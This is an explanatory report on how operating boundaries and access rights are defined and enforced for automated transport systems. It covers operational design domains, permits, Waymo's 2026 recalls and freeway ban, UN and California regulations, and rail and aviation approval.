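# Setting and enforcing operating boundaries and access rights for AI systems in road, rail and air transport

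## What an operating boundary is in road, rail and air transport

An operating boundary is a limit on where, when and how an automated system may work, and on what it may control. Software now drives taxis and metro trains, flies drones and helps controllers manage air traffic. For each use, somebody has decided beforehand which places, conditions and tasks the software is fit for. That decision has to take a form that a vehicle, a dispatcher and a regulator can all apply, and crossing the boundary must trigger a response.

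A robotaxi that picks up a passenger in San Francisco on a wet evening operates under limits on place, time and weather. The company keeps the car inside a geofence, a line on a map that the car may not cross, and may call its cars in when the rain gets heavy. Other limits apply to commands. The driving software may steer, brake and choose a lane, while the passenger's app may do little more than set a destination. An employee giving remote assistance, or help from elsewhere, may advise the car or authorise a manoeuvre but does not steer. There are also limits on data and systems. The driving software needs the cameras and the map but not the passenger's payment details, and a garage that reads the car's fault logs does not need to alter its software. An access right is permission to read given data or issue given commands. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only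 the access its task needs.

A car can stay within one kind of limit while breaking another. A robotaxi on an approved street, in dry weather and at a legal speed, is still out of bounds if an outsider's program is directing where it goes.

### Design domain, permitted scope and operating scope

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function", according to the definition quoted in *Setting AI in context* (Heyn et al., 2022). The definition includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on driving automation.

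Aviation and rail have adopted the term operational design domain (ODD) and often apply it to something smaller than a vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an ODD for a single machine-learning component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits of a whole system do not always match the limits of the data such a component works on. For example, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which follows a German specification for rail, describes an image-reading system whose ODD consists of a range of brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of at most 5 millimetres. A train could be running in approved weather while its camera produced images outside the range the software was developed for.

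The ODD of a working robotaxi can be very wide. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, filed a *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) in California that covers every type of road from driveways to freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice on the road. That exclusion and the boundaries on the accompanying map are almost the only limits in practice.

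An ODD is the developer's account of what the system can do, and it carries no permission. A public authority decides which part of the ODD, and which functions, the operator may use; this is the permitted scope. The operator is whoever runs the service, be it a robotaxi company, a railway, an airline, a drone operator or a control centre. It decides in turn in which conditions to let the system run at a given time, and this is the operating scope. With D for the design domain, P for the permitted scope and S for the operating scope, the rule is

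S ⊆ P ∩ D,

or in words, the operating scope must lie inside both the permitted scope and the design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats a domain as a set of combinations of attributes, with the conditions around the vehicle at this moment as one such combination. That makes the rule easy to apply: take the present speed, rainfall, road type and hour together, and ask whether the combination belongs to each set.

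The second test is worth keeping even if the authority permits only part of D, which puts P inside D and makes the test seem redundant. Permits are often less detailed than engineering documents, and a developer may discover after the permit is granted that the system can handle fewer conditions than its ODD includes.

Waymo's three scopes diverged in November 2026. Its stated ODD included freeways, but on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. P shrank, while the stated D did not change. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets. These included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the Californian order had no force, so S became smaller than P in those cities.

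### A worked example

The values below are invented, for a robotaxi service in one city.

| Condition | Design domain (D) | Permitted scope (P) | Operating scope (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | streets and freeways | streets | streets |
| Speed | up to 65 mph | up to 45 mph | up to 35 mph |
| Rain | up to 10 mm per hour | no limit | up to 6 mm per hour |
| Hours | all | 06:00 to midnight | 06:00 to 22:00 |

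Real permits have looked much like the middle column. The March 2024 version of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* allowed Zoox to test at up to 40 mph in Foster City and up to 45 mph in part of San Francisco, in clear conditions, light rain and fog. Such limits can depend on one another, so a single maximum for each condition will not always describe them.

Suppose the invented car is on a street at noon, at 30 mph, in rain of 8 mm per hour. It is outside S but inside P and D, so the operator has broken only its own rule. If a dispatcher sent the car out despite the forecast, the dispatcher is at fault. If the rain began during the trip and the car failed to detect it, whoever supplied the software or the weather data is at fault.

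If the same trip takes place at half past midnight on a dry night, the car is capable of the drive and may put nobody in danger, but it is outside P. The operator has breached its permit and answers to the authority for the breach.

At noon in rain of 12 mm per hour, the operator has complied with the permit, which has no rain limit, but the car is outside D, where the developer does not vouch for the system. The operator is at fault for using the system beyond its design. The developer shares the fault if it promised that the car would detect such rain and stop. It is also fair to ask the authority why its permit had no rain limit.

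If the car hits a parked van at noon on a dry street at 30 mph, it has not violated its operating boundary, because the trip was within every limit. Either the developer set the boundary too wide or the system failed in conditions it should have handled.

Dividing the blame in this way is harder in practice for robotaxis, because the developer and operator are often the same company. Waymo owns all the vehicles in its recalls, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether its engineers or its dispatchers made a given mistake.

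### Four kinds of violation

A boundary violation is any operation outside the ODD, the permitted scope, the operating scope or the access rights. Violations have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Conditions may change around a vehicle that is operating correctly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and carried on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator that covers 3,791 driving systems, records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The ODD that Waymo filed in California in August still included all rain, so the protection came from the narrower operating scope. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios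 for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard on describing ODDs, states that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet. A vehicle therefore needs a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is still within its limits. It also needs a fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer continue within them, such as handing over, stopping or landing. A fallback aims for a stable state called the minimal risk condition, or "mitigated risk condition" in the United Nations rules of 2026.

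In other cases, conditions stay the same but the vehicle enters a prohibited area. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in early November 2026, according to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways were part of the ODD, but the closed work zone was off limits to ordinary traffic. Waymo had already recalled its software over the same behaviour in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, only the first of which better perception would fix. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

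Software can also exceed its authority while the vehicle is where it should be. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, states that when obstacle detection has stopped an unattended train, the train should continue only after an authorised and competent person has reactivated it. That person must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. A train that restarted by itself would break this limit even if its software had correctly determined that the track was clear. Similarly, an air traffic control program that is only allowed to suggest instructions to a controller would exceed its authority if it transmitted one to an aircraft.

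Finally, the operator may authorise something it should not. If the company in the worked example opened freeways to its cars, each car would stay inside its operating scope for the whole trip. A monitor that compared the car's position with that scope would detect no violation, because the error is in S itself. Rule text that the California DMV proposed in 2025 would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside the disclosed ODD. Such a design would block an order to leave D, but it would not by itself block an order that stayed inside D and broke a narrower permit.

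Some incidents fit two of these descriptions. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. It was heading for a temporarily closed stretch of road, and it was also acting on its own driving decision instead of the police's.

### Levels of automation

Road, rail and air transport each grade automation on a different scale, and the scales measure different things. On the road, SAE J3016 runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the software assists a human driver. At Level 3, it drives with a person ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis such as Waymo's, it needs no such person as long as it stays inside its operational design domain (ODD). Level 5 has no ODD limits. Because a level alone doesn't specify where the system works, Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* says that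 both the level and the ODD must be specified. For example, a parking feature might be Level 4 on one fenced campus and not be designed to drive itself anywhere else.

Railways use grades of automation, GoA0 to GoA4, which divide the work between staff and machinery. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, describes GoA1 as manual driving with automatic protection. At GoA2, the train drives and stops itself, but a driver in the cab starts it and watches the track. A GoA3 train has only an attendant, who can take control in an emergency, and a GoA4 train has nobody on board who is competent to operate it. The step from GoA2 to GoA3 is the important one for operating boundaries, because the technical system takes over preventing collisions with obstacles and people.

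Aviation's scale is more about decisions than driving. In EASA (2026), Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, and Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI works with little or no human intervention in real time. Guidance on Level 3 is still in draft. In June 2026 EASA released a concept paper for comment that explores this level, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA's scale is the closest of the three to a limit on commands, and it can apply as readily to a control room as to an aircraft.

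### Who draws the limits

In road transport, the developer sets the first boundary. The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules, which the law firm Sidley summarised in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), require the manufacturer to describe the ODD by geography, road, weather, light and surrounding traffic. Permission may then come from more than one agency. In California, the DMV approves the ODD, but after it enlarged Waymo's area in November 2025, Waymo still had to ask the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The operator narrows the approved boundary from day to day. People who close a lane with cones or direct traffic through a junction also set limits,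 which may not appear on any map or permit. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view.

Less has to be perceived on the spot on a railway than on a road. The infrastructure manager, which runs the track and signals, issues each train a movement authority, the signalling system's permission to run to a stated point and no further. The company that runs the train adds its own limits, and the regulator can require the two to work together. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, an unattended train entering service must be unable to move, even with a movement authority, until its doors are proven locked, no emergency alarm is outstanding and no maintenance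 restriction applies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that the clearance area beside the track matters most for an automated train and is much easier to describe than a street.

In aviation, the applicant for approval proposes the limits and the authority questions them. EASA suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, which decisions the system may influence, and what it should not be used for. The airline or drone operator then works within the approved limits, and air traffic control decides which airspace is available at a given moment.

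Several parties help set and enforce an operating boundary, and people disagree about whose role should count for most. Some think the developer should define the boundary, because it knows the system best, and defend it in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Others would require a public authority's permission for each place and use before a system runs. Many signalling engineers would rely on independent enforcement, a mechanism separate from the AI that can block or override its commands. Others want a human supervisor to watch the system and be able to intervene, because written limits cannot cover every situation. Security specialists tend to start by restricting access, because software cannot misuse a control or record it cannot reach. Most real operations combine several of these approaches.

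## The case for letting the developer define the boundary

The developer of an automated system knows which sensors the system has, which conditions its engineers trained and tested the software in, and which tests went badly. Supporters of developer-set boundaries think the developer should write the ODD because it has this knowledge. They also expect the developer to argue in a safety case that the system is acceptably safe everywhere inside the ODD, and to widen the ODD only as evidence grows.

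Part of their argument follows from what an ODD is. Ali Shakeri of the German Aerospace Center observes in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that an ODD belongs to a particular vehicle system and changes whenever its makers alter the sensors or the design. If a company swaps a camera for one that sees less well at dusk, the ODD shrinks immediately, although the streets and the law are the same. If a public authority wrote the limits, it would have to learn of the new camera and test it before correcting them. It would also need separate limits for two companies' cars on the same street.

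Supporters also argue that a developer is easier to hold responsible for a crash if it wrote the ODD itself, because it has vouched for every condition and cannot blame limits set by someone else. DGITM (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, quotes guidance that the manufacturer or another entity "should define and document" the ODD of each highly automated system "as tested for use on public roadway". French traffic law then requires the system to prompt the driver to take back control when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they soon will not.

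Supporters of developer-defined boundaries think the usual alternative, a fixed test, suits driving software badly. Engineers can tune a car to brake for a dummy at the test speed, but a regulator learns little from that result about whether the car would brake for a child who steps out from behind a van in the rain.

### Writing an ODD as a set of allowed values

ISO 34503, which is meant mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, gives developers a common hierarchy of attributes. Its three main branches divide into narrower ones, down to attributes that can be given a value. The scenery branch, for example, includes the drivable area, which in turn includes the lanes and their dimensions.

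| Branch | What it covers | An entry a developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | zones, roads, junctions, bridges, tunnels, roadworks | motorways only, no tunnels |
| Environmental conditions | weather, smoke and dust, light, connectivity | rain up to 10 mm per hour |
| Dynamic elements | other traffic, and the vehicle's own speed | no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h |

The standard does not cover how to test the attributes or monitor them in use, according to the scope in ISO's final draft. A developer's entry for rainfall could therefore fully meet the standard even if the car cannot measure rain.

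Shakeri objects to the common practice of calling such a list of attributes an "ODD taxonomy", because the attributes describe the world in which any vehicle might drive. An ODD exists only once a developer has selected the values that one system can handle.

His formal version gives each attribute A₁, A₂, … Aₙ a set of possible values D₁, D₂, … Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. A statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "speed < 60". A specification joins statements with "and" and "not", and the ODD is the set of combinations that make the specification true.

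Shakeri's example is a car that may drive on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. In ordinary English, "up to 60" allows the car to travel at exactly 60 km/h, but his formula for the rule, "speed < 60", does not.

Shakeri leaves conditional statements, in which one limit depends on another, to future work, though "and" and "not" are enough to write a simple one. Suppose the developer adds an invented rule that the car may not exceed 40 km/h in rain heavier than 4 mm per hour. Using "≤" for the speed limit, the specification becomes

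road = motorway ∧ pedestrians = none ∧ speed ≤ 60 ∧ ¬(rain > 4 ∧ speed > 40),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Two situations show how it works.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Road | motorway | motorway |
| Pedestrians | none | none |
| Speed | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Rain | 2 mm per hour | 6 mm per hour |
| Road, pedestrian and speed limits | met | met |
| Rule linking rain and speed | met | broken |
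| Result | inside the ODD | outside the ODD |

In situation B, the car may drive at 50 km/h on a dry day, and it may drive in rain of 6 mm per hour if it goes slowly enough. Only doing both at once is outside its ODD, and the car can return to the ODD by slowing to 40 km/h.

Situation A could also involve thick fog, which the specification does not mention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute that the specification leaves out may take any value, so the car is still inside its ODD at 50 km/h in fog. Under the opposite reading, anything unlisted is forbidden, so the car is outside. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about whether the car should be on the road. The developer has to state which reading applies, and a regulator should ask if it has not.

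A run-time monitor evaluates the same formula during the drive using sensor readings, which may be inaccurate. If the rain sensor can be wrong by 1 mm per hour, a reading of 3.5 could mean real rain of 4.5, so the lower speed limit may already apply. Shakeri notes that methods for measuring these attributes remain largely unstandardised.

### Arguing for the ODD in a safety case

The safety case has to support the claim made in the specification, usually by breaking it into smaller claims that engineers can test. For the hypothetical motorway car, the developer would have to show that it keeps its lane, detects stopped vehicles, slows down when rainfall exceeds 4 mm per hour, and stops safely if a pedestrian unexpectedly appears. Simulation, track tests and road driving can all supply evidence, as long as they cover the conditions in the claim. For example, a million miles of driving in dry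 weather would provide little evidence of how the car performs in heavy rain.

Testing a system in rare conditions can take a long time. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, m miles without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/m per mile. To show fewer than one failure per million miles in heavy rain, a company would need about 3 million failure-free miles in heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 2% of its driving, the fleet would have to cover a total of 150 million miles. The target and the 2% are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare condition. Developers therefore rely on simulation and track tests for such conditions, and they have good reason to start with a narrow ODD and expand it.

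Software updates make the total mileage harder to use as evidence, because an earlier version of the software drove the earlier miles. The developer needs a routine for deciding which evidence still holds after a change. This routine is part of its safety management system, the organisation's standing procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and correcting faults. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that is wary of letting companies vouch for themselves, supports requiring both documents. It argues that together they help keep safety assurances up to date as developers change their software and expand the places where it drives.

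### What the United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both start from the developer's own description of the ODD. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they apply from Level 3 upwards and that other rules cover driver assistance.

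The developer must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and poses no unreasonable risk. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the required evidence as simulation, closed-track tests and real-world driving across the ODD. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet what UN News describes as strict credibility criteria.

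The safety management system must cover the whole life of the product and pass an audit. Its obligations apply to suppliers and software firms as well as the carmaker. The rules also assume that the driving software will not keep learning inside the vehicle in ways that change how it drives, since a car that retrained itself on the road would soon differ from the one described in its safety case.

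Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the drafting of vehicle rules.

Vehicles in service must store data about automated driving, and manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list operation outside the ODD among the reportable events, alongside collisions, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications, so a manufacturer has to report that a car left its ODD even if nobody was hurt.

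Neither text became binding law in June. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty and was still a draft in the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of the members object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In places that use this treaty, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, a regulator must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

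Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The forum establishes such a regulation by vote, but each country then has to write it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that decides it cannot do so sends the forum its reasons in writing. China has already published its own mandatory standard. In August, Sandhu and colleagues expected Regulation No. 26 to enter into force about a month after formal notification, with wider implementation in 2027.

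The developer's claims carry very different weight under the two treaties. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority examines the safety case before sale. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Unless national rules add a review, it's possible that nobody outside the company would read the same safety case until something goes wrong.

### The debate over new cities

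A separate guidance document is meant to explain how to apply both texts without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles asked in September that the forum discuss it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. Two passages in the guidance affect how much a developer can do based on an existing ODD.

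Under a passage on expansion to a new city, a developer might not need to change the ODD if the new area falls within it and the developer has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or traffic behaviour in the area differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the developer must amend the safety case. The passage was in square brackets because the drafters had not agreed on its wording, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal from the summer to remove the brackets.

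The mention of behaviour came from WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick. In April it argued that the earlier draft was factually wrong because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records WMG's proposal to refer to traffic density and types of dynamic element, and to add behaviour to the sentence about traffic laws.

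It is sensible to distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from the safety case. A robotaxi service might expand to a second city with the same kinds of road, weather and traffic density, but where drivers cut in much closer. Every attribute in the ODD would still have an allowed value, but the evidence that the car can cope would have been gathered among drivers who leave more room. The ODD alone would let the company expand, while an honest safety case would require it to stop and test first. The weakness is that the company will usually be the first to judge whether drivers in the new city behave differently.

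### What counts as operating outside the ODD

The guidance also has to define when a car has left its ODD, since that triggers a report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise that replaces the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which does not imply blame. A sudden cloudburst can put a car outside its ODD through no one's fault, and a manufacturer may report such an event more readily if it is not labelled a violation.

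The compromise also refers to "an ADS feature", meaning one function of the automated driving system, instead of "the ADS". A car might have one feature for motorways and another for parking, each with its own ODD. If the motorway feature switched itself on in a car park, it would be outside its ODD even though the parking feature could have operated there. The compromise has an "or" between two of the listed cases, so a manufacturer cannot argue that both must occur together.

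### Aircraft and trains

In aviation, EASA proposed a comparable approach in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published for comment in November 2025. Its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI focus on machine learning at EASA's Levels 1 and 2, where the software assists a person or acts under human oversight. The company applying for approval describes the ODD, and EASA decides whether to accept the case for it.

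EASA's method ties the ODD closely to data. The applicant lists the parameters within which a machine-learning component must work, relates them to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and shows that the training and test data cover them. For a camera system that recognises runways, the parameters might include distance, approach angle, haze and time of day. If the developer finds that it has hardly any images of wet runways at dusk, it can collect more or remove that combination from the ODD. Checking each parameter separately could miss the gap, because the data might contain plenty of images of wet runways and plenty taken at dusk.

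The German project safe.trAIn, which began in 2022 and was led by Siemens, took on a similar problem for driverless regional trains. A driverless metro can rely on tunnels, fences and platform doors to keep people off the track, but a regional line has level crossings and open platforms, so a driverless train needs a way to detect a person or a fallen tree. The project's partners worked on a safety argument for an AI system that detects such obstacles. They had to fit it into a railway approval process developed around conventional software, in which engineers can trace each function to a written requirement. Nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour in that way, so the argument has to draw on the quality of the data, the robustness of the model and tests across the ODD.

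Railways have an advantage here because the route is fixed and the developer can survey all of it. A developer can also state the limits of a component in numbers, as with the image-reading system whose ODD allowed a rotation of at most 30 degrees. An assessor can then test the software on an image rotated by 31 degrees.

### A safety case in US federal law

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. A House subcommittee voted in February 2026 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Another bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would restrict vehicles to the operational design domain (ODD) that their manufacturers define.

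A duty to write a safety case does not determine who reads it. In its February comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment.

### Boundaries drawn too wide or too vaguely

A developer has a commercial reason to claim a wide ODD, because it can then carry paying passengers on more streets and at more hours. The duty to produce evidence for every condition discourages this, but only if somebody outside the company can examine the evidence and reject it.

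The reporting rules may even reward developers for defining a wide ODD. Waymo's Californian ODD includes all rain, so rain can never put one of its cars outside it. Under the UN rules, a competitor that set its limit at 10 mm per hour would have to report a drive through a heavier storm. Ranking the two companies by their reports of operation outside the ODD would therefore place the more cautious one below Waymo.

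Vagueness also protects a developer. Suppose an ODD allows "light rain" and a car skids when 5 mm falls in an hour. The company can maintain that this was light rain and the regulator can disagree, but measuring the rainfall won't settle the dispute because the ODD sets no threshold. The benchmark of a competent and careful human driver is also vague. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to clarify how it would measure equivalence to such a driver if it adopted the standard, because manufacturers and regulators both need objective criteria.

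Supporters of the developer's role have a good answer to vagueness, which is to make developers use standard attributes with measurable values. ASAM, which writes technical standards for vehicle development, has worked on a machine-readable format called OpenODD. The OpenODD concept paper requires a specification to be "measurable and verifiable" for the attributes it covers. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG, who led the project, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the format would let manufacturers exchange ODDs and give authorities a common understanding of them. If the ODD in the skidding example had allowed rain of up to 4 mm per hour, a weather record could have proved the breach.

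The UN rules do not yet require a common format for describing ODDs. A drafting group's list of topics from May 2026 (reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs) still includes a taxonomy for describing them, and the group expects at least two rounds of amendments. Until the rules set a format, two manufacturers could both comply while describing their ODDs in terms that cannot be compared. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) finds possible mismatches among the regulations and proposes giving the ODD a larger role in an overall approach.

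Another reply is that developers can publish the boundaries they set. Waymo's filing is public, so anyone can see how little it excludes, but not whether the company has enough evidence to support operating in the conditions it includes. Consumer Reports wants companies to disclose more about what happens in service, including whether a crash occurred outside the ODD, whether the car tried to reach a minimal risk condition, and how many miles the fleet drove, without which a crash count cannot show whether a system is safe.

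An ODD can be precise and still too wide, and neither measurable attributes nor publication will correct that. "All rain" is a clear limit, but only someone who can compare the claim with the test results can find that it goes too far. The audit is therefore the most important of the replies. It has to examine the evidence for particular conditions, since a company can have excellent procedures and still have driven very little in heavy rain. The UN texts provide for evaluation of the safety case and possible confirmatory tests. For the United States, Consumer Reports suggests that NHTSA either evaluate safety claims itself or require independent experts to verify them.

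## The case for permission from a public authority

Supporters of public permission think an authority should decide before an AI system runs whether to allow it, for each place and use. Their main reason is that much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, such as a cyclist beside a robotaxi, who has not accepted the company's terms as the passenger has. A city may also have reasons not to want 500 robotaxis outside a hospital, even if a good safety case shows that a robotaxi is acceptably safe.

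A company also has more to gain from expansion than its neighbours do. Suppose expanding into a new district would earn a robotaxi company $1 million a year, but the extra cars would cause $3 million a year in injuries, late buses and delayed fire engines. If claims cost the company $500,000 a year, it still gains $500,000, and everyone else bears the remaining $2.5 million. Even an honest company could decide to expand, because it isn't charged for harms such as late buses. These figures are invented and leave out what passengers gain.

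An authority can also assess the combined effect of separate companies' operations. Two robotaxi firms might each prove that 50 cars near a hospital leave ambulances enough room, but neither can prove that the combined 100 cars will, because neither controls the other's fleet. Similarly, two drone operators can each have a sound safety case and still send their aircraft through the same point at the same moment.

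Officials know least about a system when its developer first applies. Supporters therefore want permits to be limited at first, to expand as evidence comes in, and to remain easy to withdraw. A permanent licence would bind the public to a decision officials made before they had much evidence.

### How a company earns a permit in California

California adopted rules of this kind on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a sequence in which a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service.

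| Stage | Who is on board | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles (10,001 lb or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | a trained test driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Driverless testing | nobody in the driver's seat, no paying passengers | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Deployment | customers or commercial freight | no set mileage | no set mileage |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the intended ODD before it starts the first stage on public roads. The miles in the table must then cover that entire ODD. A truck developer may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if it files the reports that California would have required. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles at each stage.

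San Francisco's officials thought the 50,000-mile figure for light vehicles was far too low. SFCTA (2025), the county's transportation authority, pointed out that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would reach it in 20 days. A company could therefore go from its first test with a driver to a full driverless service in less than two months. Vehicles on the Bay Bridge alone travel more than 50,000 miles in one three-hour morning peak.

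The arithmetic supports the objection. By the 3/m rule used earlier for heavy rain, 50,000 miles without a serious failure show only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven, so a car could pass the mileage test and still be thousands of times more dangerous than a human driver.

The mileage is only a minimum, and the company must also supply other evidence. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant for driverless deployment to report its collisions, its hard braking and every time in the previous 12 months that a car stopped in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve it. The applicant also describes its safety case, including cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. The DMV may consult outside experts, and it approves the application only if it is satisfied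 that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Officials do not automatically see all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the department's changes to its draft, says that companies should describe how their evidence supports the safety case. They do not have to submit all of it, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. A reviewer may therefore read that a car passed its wet-road tests but not see the results without asking for them.

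### Which changes need new permission

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes. It needs approval to operate at a different level of automation, on a new type of road, in a new area, with a new vehicle model or at different hours. It also needs approval to drop a restriction, such as one on driving in fog, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. For most light vehicles, the new application requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated description of the safety case.

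The robotaxi service in the earlier worked example had permission to use streets at up to 45 mph between 06:00 and midnight. To add freeways at 65 mph, the company would have to apply because of both the road type and the speed. It would also have to apply to run all night. Raising its top speed on streets to 55 mph would not be on the list, because the increase is only 10 mph.

The list also omits larger fleets and new driving software. A company could grow from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same district, or replace the program that decides when to brake, without making any of the seven changes. This is a weak point in the case for public permission, since fleet size is one of the things an authority is supposed to be better placed to judge. The DMV can reduce a fleet only after the cars are on the street.

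Under these rules, cities receive notice of a deployment but cannot veto it. Before deployment, the company must send each local authority a description of the operational design domain (ODD), a list of the public roads it will use, the start date, and the days and times of operation.

### How the DMV narrows a permit

The DMV can restrict a service without closing it. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, withdraw permission for a type of road or weather, shorten the hours, or require a person in the vehicle again. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

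Intermediate penalties make the threat of enforcement more believable. A regulator that could only shut down a whole company might hesitate to act on a fault that appeared on one type of road, and the company would know this.

For an ordinary suspension, the DMV gives 30 days' written notice. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone could finish investigating. CBS News reported that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on this ground in November 2026. The DMV can also act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or deployed undisclosed functions. The company may then demand a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the order remains in force in the meantime.

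### Notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Since 1 July 2026, new rules have allowed officers who see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to its manufacturer.

After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept, or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer believed the car had put people in danger and marked the notice for priority review. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company that misses either deadline may have its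 permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

Both periods start when the manufacturer receives the notice, so a priority notice could reach the DMV more than 24 hours after the dangerous manoeuvre. If the officer saw the violation but did not stop the car, the officer must send copies of the notice to the DMV and the manufacturer within 72 hours of the incident. If the officer stopped the car, the rules require only the manufacturer to inform the DMV.

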